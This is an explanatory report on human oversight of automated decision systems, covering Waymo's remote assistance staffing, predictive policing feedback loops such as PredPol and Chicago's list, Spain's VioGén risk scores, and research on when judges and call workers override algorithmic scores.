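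A wrong "Yes" would have been much less serious, because the car would only have waited longer than it had to. Waymo could therefore require a second agent to confirm any "No" about a school bus, though this would take a few more seconds and more staff.

The Michigan agent is closer to the people Elish had in mind than Vasquez is. The agent was responsible for one answer, given through an interface Waymo designed, and had no part in deciding that one word should be enough to send the car past a bus.

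### Forty-three cars for each agent

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty around the world at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars:

3,000 / 70 ≈ 43 cars per agent

Waymo doesn't ask agents to watch all 43 vehicles in turn, and its figures show that they couldn't, because an agent would have only about 1.4 seconds per minute to look at each one.

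Answering requests is more feasible. Having 70 agents on duty at all times provides 11,760 agent-hours a week. Waymo's cars made more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 per agent-hour. If every trip led to one request that took an agent 30 seconds, each agent would be busy for about 17 minutes of every hour. The real load could be much lower or higher, because some of the 70 handle only emergencies and Waymo treats the number of requests as confidential.

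An average is also a poor guide to staffing when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent remote assistance a request to confirm this. Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but that a surge of requests had created a backlog.

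In a hypothetical example, 70 agents can each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total. If 700 cars send a request at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes, even if no other city needs help. A car stopped for that long is a minor nuisance in a car park but seriously obstructs traffic in the middle of a junction.

School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says that hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled at junctions during a power cut and blocked emergency vehicles, and the mayor asked the company to remove them. Human drivers also crowd the roads in a power cut, but each can decide what to do at a dead traffic light without waiting in a queue for remote help.

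Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross such junctions with fewer requests. This reduces the chance of another backlog by taking people out of some decisions. It is probably the right change for dead traffic lights, where the rule is clear. For a school bus, it would remove a person from the decision instead of adding one, as a second agent would, and Waymo would have to be confident that the software was better than the person it replaced.

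When remote staff can't solve a problem, whoever is nearby has to deal with it. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car, according to School Bus Fleet. First responders had intervened in at least six similar incidents. They never agreed to supervise the cars, and they aren't counted in the ratio of cars to agents.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued that the figure would help competitors and is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. Waymo is right that a raw count would be misleading, because a cautious car may send many unnecessary requests. But without the number of requests, the waiting times and the share of wrong answers, nobody outside a company can tell whether 43 cars per agent is reasonable. An auditor hired by Waymo reviewed its programme in 2025 and found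 that it followed the industry's guidelines. This is some reassurance, but the Austin incident happened afterwards.

Markey's own office, not a Senate committee, ran the inquiry, and he couldn't force the companies to answer. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he then asked NHTSA to investigate.

### Jobs that people have time to do

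The decisions that a person can usefully make in or for a driverless car depend on how soon the harm would follow.

| Situation | Time to act | Who can help |
|---|---|---|
| A child runs into the road just ahead | A second or two | Only the car, or a driver who is already braking |
| The car fails to react to someone crossing ahead | Two to four seconds in Tempe | A monitor on board who is already watching |
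| The car requests a takeover on a clear road | As long as the warning allows | A driver on board, if the warning comes early enough |
| A stopped car can't interpret the scene | From seconds to minutes | Remote staff, if one is free |
| The car has crashed or broken down | Minutes | Remote staff and people at the scene |

Remote staff can't do the first two jobs, however many there are. Even if Waymo employed 3,000 people at a time to watch one car each, they would face the same boredom as Vasquez, and they would also have a delay and no brakes.

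On-board monitors are useful while a company tests a system that still makes frequent mistakes, because the mistakes keep them alert and give them something to correct. As the system improves, each monitor prevents fewer crashes and finds it harder to pay attention. The company then can't treat her as the main safeguard, and it needs automatic braking and attention checks that still work when her attention lapses.

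Remote staff can best help a car that has already stopped somewhere safe and needs a fact or a suggestion. They then have time to look properly, and a second person can check any answer that could be dangerous. This depends on the car detecting that it needs help. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023 didn't, and it started to pull over before anyone could have told it to stay where it was.

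## How a crime forecast is made, and how it feeds on its own results

A sergeant using a forecast to assign patrols has more time to think than anyone supervising a moving autonomous car, but less chance of finding out whether the software was right. Whatever officers find on the streets the software flags also goes into the records used to make the next forecast.

### A background rate and its aftershocks

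PredPol is one of the best-known forecasting programs, partly because its developers published the formula, which they borrowed from the study of earthquakes. A burglar who succeeds on one street often comes back, so one burglary raises the risk of another for a while, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that police tried in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The software divides the map into cells 150 metres square and calculates a crime rate for each one:

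λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ is the expected number of crimes per day, and μ is the cell's background rate, which the software estimates from the past year's records. The sum covers every earlier crime in the cell, with tᵢ as the time of crime i. Each crime initially raises the rate by θω, and this increase fades faster when ω is larger. On average, one crime sets off θ further crimes.

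Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, so a burglary adds 0.02 to the rate at first and half as much after a week. The sergeant's street had burglaries one and eight days ago. Station Road has a higher background rate, but its last burglary was 30 days ago.

| Street | Background rate | Added by past burglaries | Rate today | Rate in a week, if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant's street | 0.020 | 0.018 + 0.009 | 0.047 | 0.033 |
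| Station Road | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.040 |

The sergeant's street ranks higher today, but Station Road will overtake it within a week. Even today, the chance of a burglary on the sergeant's street is only about 1 in 22. The formula also leaves out this morning's arrest. If the man in custody committed both burglaries, the 0.027 they add to the rate is probably too high.

To estimate μ, θ and ω, the software starts with a guess at their values and uses it to calculate the chance that each past crime was an aftershock. A burglary on the sergeant's street today would more likely than not be an aftershock, because past burglaries contribute more than half of the rate. The software then sets θ to the average of these chances over all crimes, recalculates μ and ω, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. In the trials it did this early every morning, and the 20 highest-ranked cells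 in each police division became the patrol map.

### Chicago's list of people

In 2013 Chicago police began piloting the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting or homicide, as victim or offender. An early version used data on whom a person had been arrested with and whether any of those people had later been victims of homicide. Later versions gave scores of up to 500, based on factors such as the person's age at their latest arrest, their previous arrests and how often they had been shot.

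Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* describes Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old who was on the list although he had no record of violence. He found out when a police officer came to his home unannounced and warned him not to commit further crimes. A high score could mean that someone was likely to shoot or to be shot, and the two cases call for very different police visits.

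Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the 2013 pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The 426 people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers also found the list included too few future homicide victims for the pilot to have a meaningful effect on crime.

That would be true of almost any list so short in a city of about 2.7 million people. Even if everyone on the list had been 50 times as likely as the average Chicago resident to be killed, they would have accounted for less than 1 per cent of the city's homicide victims.

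The extra arrests may mean that the list had identified people who were going to shoot someone, or that detectives used it to look for suspects. If detectives used it that way, the new arrests could raise the same people's scores the next time. This would be a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data used to produce its next output.

### Sixty records to forty

Where officers patrol affects which crimes they record, so patrol patterns can skew crime forecasts, even those that leave out race. PredPol uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, and The Markup (2021) reports the company's position that leaving out race eliminates the possibility of civil rights violations.

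*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to analyse this feedback loop. Suppose police send one patrol a day to either North or South. The two districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime. But past records show 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. Each morning, the police choose a district at random, weighted by each district's share of recorded crimes.

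Over 1,000 days, the police can expect to visit North 600 times and South 400 times, and to find about 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. The records will then show about 120 crimes in North and 80 in South, the same split as before, which seems to confirm that North has more crime. If the police instead tossed a coin each morning to choose between them, the split would gradually move towards the correct 50 to 50.

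Luck can shift the split in any run. After a start of 60 to 40, North's share usually settles between 50 and 70 per cent, but nothing in the process moves it towards the true split.

Now suppose a visit to South has an 11 per cent chance of finding a crime, while a visit to North still has a 10 per cent chance. South should get about 52 per cent of patrols. In the model, South eventually gets all of them, because each visit there is slightly more likely to produce a record, and each record leads to more visits.

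This can take a very long time. A rough calculation from the model, ignoring chance, suggests that with one patrol a day, South would need about 180 years just to catch up with North's records. Discarding old records, as real software does, speeds this up. If each record lasts 100 days on average, South reaches 90 per cent of patrols after seven or eight years. The shift is faster when the difference in crime is larger. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime. Nearly all patrols went to the area with more crime within 1,000 days, although its correct share was 57 per cent.

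Their correction discards a larger share of the records from places that police visit more. If North gets 60 per cent of patrols, the police delete at random 60 per cent of the crimes that patrols record there and 40 per cent of those they record in South. In the example with equal crime rates, North's 60 new records and South's 40 each fall to 24. The correction keeps all records of crimes that residents report, because patrols didn't produce them.

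In simulations, the corrected model approached the true rates. When the researchers filtered PredPol's data the same way, its formula also gave forecasts around the right ratio, though they were very noisy. The correction requires police to know how their patrols were divided. It also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts, so it wouldn't help if they searched teenagers in one and drove past them in the other.

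### Oakland's drug records

The Oakland estimates came from an earlier study, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which ran PredPol's published formula on police records of drug crime in the city. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because a national health survey provides data on drug use that doesn't come from the police. They combined the survey with census data to estimate how many drug users lived in each cell.

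The researchers' estimates showed drug users living all over the city, while police records clustered in a few poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods. The software's forecasts followed the records. Isaac, one of the researchers, explains in *Human in the Loop* (2018) that police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The researchers then assumed that patrols would sometimes discover extra crime in the targeted cells. As these discoveries entered the data, the forecasts for those cells rose further above the rest.

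Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, replies that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. PredPol also said it didn't forecast drug crime, though Isaac cites emails in which the company's lobbyist told San Francisco's police that it did.

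A stronger objection is that drug possession has no victim to call the police, so officers' own activity produces most of the records. The Oakland drug data are therefore close to a worst case. The study shows that the formula reproduces any imbalance in the records, but not how large the imbalance would be for burglary.

### Crimes that victims report

According to Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, most place-based systems forecast crimes that victims usually report, such as burglary and robbery. A resident who finds a broken window calls the police whether or not a patrol went past that night.

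Ensign and colleagues' equations can show how much this helps. The table gives the share of patrols that South eventually gets if the data contain only crimes that patrols find, and the share it gets if victims' reports have equal weight.

| Crime rates, North and South | South's correct share | Patrol finds only | Equal weight on victims' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52% | 100% | 54% |
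| 10% and 20% | 67% | 100% | 73% |

Victims' reports prevent the runaway result and leave a much smaller error. The reply is therefore largely right for burglary, provided that victims in both districts are equally likely to call the police.

Victims often don't report crimes. Isaac cites research on American victims from 1973 to 2005 which found that only 32 per cent of property crimes were reported, and that non-white victims were less likely to report. Another study he cites estimated that Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Where people have stopped calling, a forecast that relies on their calls will lead to too few patrols. This error is the opposite of Oakland's, but it may affect similar neighbourhoods.

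The Los Angeles trial provides more direct evidence on arrests. It ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day the software and a crime analyst each marked cells on separate maps, and a random draw decided which map the patrol officers received. The maps looked alike, and officers didn't know there were two kinds.

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of day in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested. Arrests inside the marked cells roughly doubled on days when the software chose them, but recorded crime there rose by about as much, and arrests per crime were no higher.

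This is evidence that the software didn't make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show arrests were fair on either kind of day. They also had no data on stops and searches, although arrests make up only about 1.6 per cent of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public. Each division's trial lasted between five and eight months, which is probably too short to reveal a slow feedback loop. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, but a more important limit is that the result covers only burglary and car crime. The researchers say that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or personal information instead.

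The software also kept marking the same places. In the Southwest division, 62 per cent of the cells it marked on a given day were still marked a month later, compared with 3 per cent of the analyst's. People who live in those cells could see a police car outside week after week, even if nobody gets arrested.

### Three trials

A forecast can be accurate without reducing crime, because officers still have to do something useful when they arrive. Mohler and colleagues tested accuracy in Southwest on days when officers didn't have the map being tested. The software's cells contained 4.7 per cent of the division's burglaries and car crimes, and the analyst's contained 2.1 per cent. Randomly chosen cells would have contained about 1 per cent. The software was also more accurate than the analyst in Kent, who spent three to four hours a day studying known offenders.

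The effect on crime is less certain. On days when officers used the software's map, each 1,000 minutes they spent in the marked cells was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average levels of patrol, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4 per cent fewer than with no patrols in the cells. These figures do not compare the software's maps with the analysts' maps.

The researchers also did not randomise how long officers spent in the cells. Officers went there when they had time, and they had less time on days with many crimes. Busy days would therefore have little patrolling and a lot of crime even if patrols prevented nothing. The days when officers used the analysts' maps had the same weakness and showed about half the effect. The difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, and Brantingham and colleagues later acknowledged that the data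 can't show that the software's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' maps did.

Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014), who had no stake in the software, ran a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, described in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*. They compared districts where police aimed special operations at forecast cells with districts where police aimed them at recent clusters of crime. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the work, reports no significant difference in property crime. Forecasts might still have helped a little without the trial detecting it, since the institute's advice for future trials includes making them better able to detect differences.

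In Philadelphia, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe and his colleagues tested three ways for police to use a crime forecast. They randomly assigned 20 districts to four groups. In the first group, officers heard about the forecast cells at the start of their shift. In the second, a marked car patrolled the cells, and in the third, an unmarked car did. The fourth group carried on as usual without the software.

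Property crime in the cells with marked cars was 31 per cent lower than expected over three months. The other tactics made no meaningful difference, and no tactic clearly reduced violent crime. Cells this small have so few crimes that chance could explain much of the 31 per cent difference. Ratcliffe cautions against stating categorically that the marked cars reduced crime, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that evaluates crime programmes, rates this one "No Effects". Even a clear success wouldn't have shown that the software picked better places than an analyst would, because the experiment didn't test marked cars in cells chosen by an analyst.

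The three trials suggest that software can find places where burglary is likely at least as well as a busy analyst can. None of them shows that using the software leads to less crime than ordinary patrols of known trouble spots.

### How often a forecast is right

In 2023 The Markup published *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, an analysis of PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey. Reporters compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate of less than half a per cent.

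Even a good forecast will usually fail, because crime in any one small area is rare. In the Los Angeles test, only about one in 100 of the software's cells had a matching crime during the shift, but this was roughly five times the rate expected for random cells. A fair judgement of the Plainfield forecasts would need the same kind of comparison. Whatever it showed, almost every visit an officer makes will be to a place where no forecast crime is happening, so being in a marked cell is hardly a reason to suspect anyone.

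The police department's own use of the software is clearer evidence against it. A Plainfield captain told The Markup that officers had rarely, if ever, used the forecasts, and that the department had got rid of them.

The same question applies to scoring people, where more is at stake. The Bristol Cable (2020) reported that Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes Bristol, scored around 250,000 known offenders from 1 to 100. Wilding and Burgess's 2026 investigation for Liberty Investigates and WIRED, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, found that the force had built at least 23 models. Some predicted who would commit burglary or fail to appear in court, and others predicted who would go missing or suffer domestic abuse.

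Two of the models scored Bristol's children for their risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. At first the models used council data such as school absences and free school meals, and the official who ran the project says they mostly identified children social workers already knew. The police then wanted to cover the whole region, but other councils didn't agree to share their data, so the police used only their own data. After the change, a council employee complained that recent victims of sexual offences were getting lower risk scores than people who had committed burglaries.

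The council had stopped using both models by June 2023. Independent reviewers wanted to test them but couldn't find the source code or a list of the variables. Nobody can now work out which children the models missed, or which families came under suspicion because of a wrong score.

The force released performance figures for 13 other models, and the auditing firm Eticas reviewed them for the journalists. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people the burglary model flagged went on to commit the offence. The force says it never used this model and that an automated process kept producing the figures.

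The force does use its Offender Management App, and the latest figures for the model behind it date from July 2025. The model identifies one in three of the people who offend, and one in four of those it flags don't offend. If 900 people offended, the model would flag 300 of them along with 100 others, and miss 600.

A feedback loop may make even these figures look better than they should. If officers watch flagged people more closely, they will record more of those people's offences, and each recorded offence counts as a correct prediction. An unflagged person who commits the same offence unseen also counts as a correct prediction. A fair test would score people without telling officers the results and then compare the scores with later offences, as the Los Angeles researchers did with maps.

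The force also compared the average scores of white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. Eticas pointed out that this doesn't test for discrimination. Two groups can have the same average score even if the model wrongly flags twice as many people in one of them. The force's website says that a dedicated ethics group reviews every product, but a spokesperson told the journalists that the group had never met, because no model had involved a potential ethical issue.

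### Dropped in some places, rebuilt in others

Kent was the first British force to try PredPol, and cancelled its contract in 2018. According to The Week's *Can you police by machine?*, Superintendent John Phillips said the software was good at predicting where crimes were likely, but it was harder to show that police had used the information to reduce crime. Chicago retired its list of people in November 2019. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year.

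PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, an American company best known for gunshot detectors, hired PredPol's engineers. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, the software from the Philadelphia trial, so the technology continued under another name.

Amnesty International wants predictive policing banned, and the European Union prohibits some scoring of individuals, but the British government is investing in new systems. In 2025 it announced plans for a map, due to be working by 2030, that would predict where in England and Wales knife crime and other offences were likely. In January 2026 it announced PoliceAI, a national centre that will test AI tools and help police forces adopt them.

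Andy Marsh was chief constable of Avon and Somerset while the force built many of its models. He now runs the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales. He told an interviewer that the college was examining about 100 AI tools already in use, including some for predictive policing. He said it would test them rigorously and then "spread them like wildfire".

If a random selection of forces got a forecasting tool a year before the rest, researchers could compare the two groups across far more districts than Philadelphia's 20. If every force gets the tool at once, there will be no comparison group, and police will again have forecasts that seem good but no way to show that they reduced crime, as in Kent.

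## What officers and judges do with a risk score

A risk score affects someone only when an officer or a judge acts on it. The officer or judge can follow a wrong score, override a right one, or override scores more readily for some groups than for others. A rule against one of these mistakes can cause more of another. For example, requiring officers to follow every score would prevent them from overriding right ones but would also make them follow every wrong one.

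### Spain's VioGén

When a woman in most parts of Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. Software called VioGén then estimates the risk that he will attack her again. Until 2025 it rated the risk on five levels, from negligible to extreme. According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a woman rated at extreme risk could get 24-hour protection, while one rated at low risk mainly got follow-up calls.

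Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it (Martínez Garay, 2025, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*). The rule prevents them from lowering a correct score, but it also means some people get protection they don't need. Officers can't raise every score, though. A commander in Seville told The New York Times that his teams receive about 20 new cases a day and couldn't protect every victim.

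In practice, officers left the risk level unchanged about 95 per cent of the time. Spanish officials gave the newspaper that figure, but Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes it from a 2014 study, so it may describe how officers worked a decade earlier. Eticas concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and hand their judgement over to the system. The figure doesn't establish that, because officers would also leave most scores unchanged if they thought them right. It would be more useful to know whether the 5 per cent they raised were the cases that needed raising.

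Choosing the right scores to raise is hard. Martínez Garay describes a study that followed 407 cases for three months. VioGén had rated 211 of the women at negligible risk, and 3 of them reported new violence, compared with 17 of the 196 it had rated at low risk or above. To correct the software's misses, officers would have had to find those 3 women among the 211. If they had raised 20 of the 211 scores at random, they would have had about a one in four chance of including at least one of them.

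Officers also influence the score before they see it. Two policewomen who spoke to Martínez Garay's team said almost every question, such as whether a man is excessively jealous, needs some interpretation. An officer who thinks a husband's behaviour is normal will answer "no" and may lower the score without overriding it. This isn't covered by the rule against lowering a score or included in the 95 per cent figure.

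### The women with low scores

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid, who lived near Madrid, told police that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. She was tired and wanted to end the interview. VioGén put her at low risk, and the police accepted the score. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said that no officer interviewed them. A judge gave her a restraining order a few days later, which her husband largely ignored. Her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help and heard that the police wouldn't do anything because her score was low. Seven weeks after she went to the police, her husband stabbed her to death.

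The New York Times found risk scores for 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had put 55 of them at negligible or low risk, the levels it gave to 83 per cent of all active cases in 2024. Women at medium risk or above made up about 17 per cent of cases but 44 per cent of these deaths, so they were killed at nearly four times the rate of women with lower scores. The comparison is rough, because the deaths go back to 2010 and extra protection probably saved some of the women with high scores. It suggests that the software does sort women by danger, but that most of the women who die will still come from the large group with low scores.

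The Interior Ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that others involved a different partner. It also says homicide is too rare to predict accurately. Partners have killed about 0.03 per cent of the women in the system since 2007. Non-fatal repeat attacks are much more common. Among women rated at low risk, 14 per cent reported further harm, as did 8 per cent of those rated at negligible risk.

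According to the Spanish government, repeat attacks have fallen from 40 to 15 per cent of cases since 2007. Spain also changed its laws on violence against women in those years, so the fall can't all be credited to VioGén. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that, apart from the far right, nobody thinks things would be better without VioGén. The critics it describes complain that few officers have training in gender-based violence.

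A judge adds little as a second check when relying on the same score as the police. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her. The New York Times reports that VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband killed her, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state.

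Del Pozo Pérez (2023) gives another account of how she got that score, describing a September 2020 ruling against the Interior Ministry, apparently in the same case. In this account, the software rated the risk "low", and the officers then recorded it as "negligible" without making further enquiries. If so, the officers judged the risk less accurately than the software did. Either way, the score understated the danger, and the judge treated it as evidence.

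A higher score doesn't guarantee safety either. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who died in a fire at her home. Police then arrested her former partner.

### What the new version changed

In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation to VioGén to assess the risk of homicide. Researchers had found that only 13 of the 35 answers had a statistically significant link to a woman's risk of being killed. If those answers indicate a high risk, the software now automatically raises a low score to medium or high, which officers could already do but rarely did, and recommends a forensic assessment. Martínez Garay credits the ministry with a real effort, but warns that predicting such rare events always produces many false alarms and that no system will prevent every death.

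A larger revision, VioGén 2, took effect on 30 June 2025. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) sets out its rules and abolishes the "negligible" risk level, so the lowest is now "low". The ministry explains that the old label was inaccurate because some women given it later suffered serious attacks. Police must review a low-risk case within 60 days if a court order is in force and within 90 days if not.

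Officers now have up to 72 hours to complete the first assessment, which gives them time to talk to witnesses and replace some of the "don't know" answers. That could have helped Hemid, whose neighbours had information to give. According to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), officials expect the extra information to make predictions more accurate.

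Abolishing a label stops police from giving a woman false reassurance, but it doesn't help anyone find the women in most danger among the many with the lowest score. Officers still see the automatic level first and can then raise it based on facts the form doesn't cover. The ministry says the final decision is the officer's, whether or not it agrees with the software. But according to a police union, some officers have more than 100 victims to look after, and they will probably have little time to disagree with the software.

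### Police in Durham and the Netherlands

Police in Spain score the danger to a victim, but other forces have scored suspects. Jorgensen and colleagues mention an early British example, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham police used to help decide what to do with people they had arrested. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain how it worked in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models*. Developers trained it on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. It consisted of 509 decision trees, each of which used some of 34 facts about a person, mostly from their criminal record, to vote for one of three forecasts for the next two years: a serious offence ("high risk"), a less serious one ("moderate") or none ("low"). HART then gave the person the forecast with the most votes.

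The forecast mattered because people rated as moderate risk could join a programme called Checkpoint and avoid prosecution if they completed it. The developers considered it worse to miss a dangerous person than to wrongly rate someone as high risk, and they designed HART accordingly. A custody officer who knew this had good reason to doubt a "high" forecast. Officers were free to disagree with HART, but there is little published evidence on how often they did so or whether they were right. Durham stopped using HART in 2020.

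Some people object to scoring suspects at all. In 2026 Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to discuss uses of AI in British policing. All four groups that assessed individual risk prediction called it unacceptable. They objected to the idea itself, not to how police carry it out, so better human review wouldn't resolve their objection. The three groups that assessed crime forecasts for places thought police could use them with rigorous checks. The organisers had recruited people who already worked on racial bias or police technology, so the results don't represent the public or the police.

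In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how Dutch police officers respond to recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some officers received a recommendation that fitted their professional intuition, and others received one that contradicted it. Half of each group also received an explanation of the recommendation.

Officers trusted and followed recommendations that confirmed what they already thought, and the explanations made no difference to their trust. An officer will therefore probably ignore the software when it contradicts her, which is good if her instinct is right and the software is wrong, but bad if she is prejudiced against someone and the software isn't.

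The Dutch result also suggests another way to read Spain's 95 per cent. An officer may accept a low score because he already thought the woman was exaggerating, not because he defers to the software. The score then gives him an official reason to do nothing more. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know what he thought before he saw the score.

### Judges who override

Researchers have measured overrides best in American courts, mainly in decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime. The records show the score, the judge's decision and, if the defendant was released, what he did. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so researchers can't simply count the judge's mistakes.

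Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. In the court they studied, chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so all the judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate roughly how people detained by strict judges would have behaved. They then compared the results of each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved.

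Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had chosen the cases at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and to overreact less to striking events. Human judgement can therefore improve on a score, but a rule that lets every judge override the algorithm also gives that power to the 90 per cent whose overrides make decisions worse.

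*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In nearly 1,900 cases, the trial randomised whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and criminal history. The score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to defendants' later behaviour.

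In a later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the score didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the score automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, partly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well without it. These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies covered different courts and measured error differently.

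Many overrides that look like errors may have another purpose. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing, not pretrial release, in Virginia, where the state gave judges risk scores for people convicted of certain non-violent crimes. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

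One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who spares a 19-year-old prison may accept the software's risk estimate and still think that prison would be wrong. The score was therefore never going to bring all the promised benefits, because following it for young defendants conflicted with what the judges thought was just.

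### Uneven overrides

People may use a risk score unfairly even if the score itself treats two groups fairly. Suppose software recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants who are equally likely to return to court. A judge overrides the recommendation and detains 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white ones. The Black defendants are then twice as likely to be in jail, and an auditor who tested only the software would not detect the disparity.

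A law passed in Kentucky in 2011 made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override this default, and *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that they did so more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

The same thing can happen when people use a score only as advice. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Each person read short descriptions of 25 defendants, and some also saw a risk score for each one. Seeing the score made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the score alone. When the score was higher than people's own estimates tended to be, it raised their predictions about a quarter more for Black defendants than for white ones.

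These participants never met a defendant and had nothing at stake except a bonus for accurate predictions, so a judge might behave differently. The Kentucky data come from real judges, but they don't show why the overrides were uneven.

### How far the court results apply to police

A bail judge holds a hearing, usually with a prosecutor and often with a defence lawyer who can point out what the score leaves out. A Spanish police officer typically has one frightened witness and nobody whose job is to challenge the form's result. Police overrides might be worse than judges' because officers hear fewer objections, or better because officers have met the victim and perhaps seen her home.

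VioGén also lets Spanish officers raise a risk score but not lower it, so they can't repeat the most obvious mistake in the court studies, releasing someone whom the score correctly rates as dangerous. Their likely mistake is failing to raise a score that is too low. A raised score does the man little harm at first. Martínez Garay argues that police can accept many false alarms because protecting a woman barely restricts her partner's rights, but that a judge shouldn't use the same score automatically to restrict his freedom.

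Police also affect the outcomes that researchers would use to judge them, since protecting a woman can prevent the attack that a raised score predicted. The 90 per cent figure in the study by Angelova and colleagues therefore isn't an estimate for police officers. But officers probably also differ widely in how well they override scores, and permission to override probably doesn't make them good at it.

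### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence for human discretion comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe their discovery that a software fault had corrupted some of the data behind the scores.

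The researchers recalculated the scores that the workers should have seen and compared them with those on the screen. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This held even for very high scores, which they could override only with a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had moved towards the software's scores after the county introduced it, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

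They could do this because they had information that the faulty calculation lacked. A worker heard the caller's allegations, which the model didn't use, and could open the family's records. Suppose the fault had wiped out a family's earlier reports, giving it a score of 4, and a neighbour called about a toddler left alone overnight. The worker could read the earlier reports, hear how worried the neighbour was, and see that 4 was too low.

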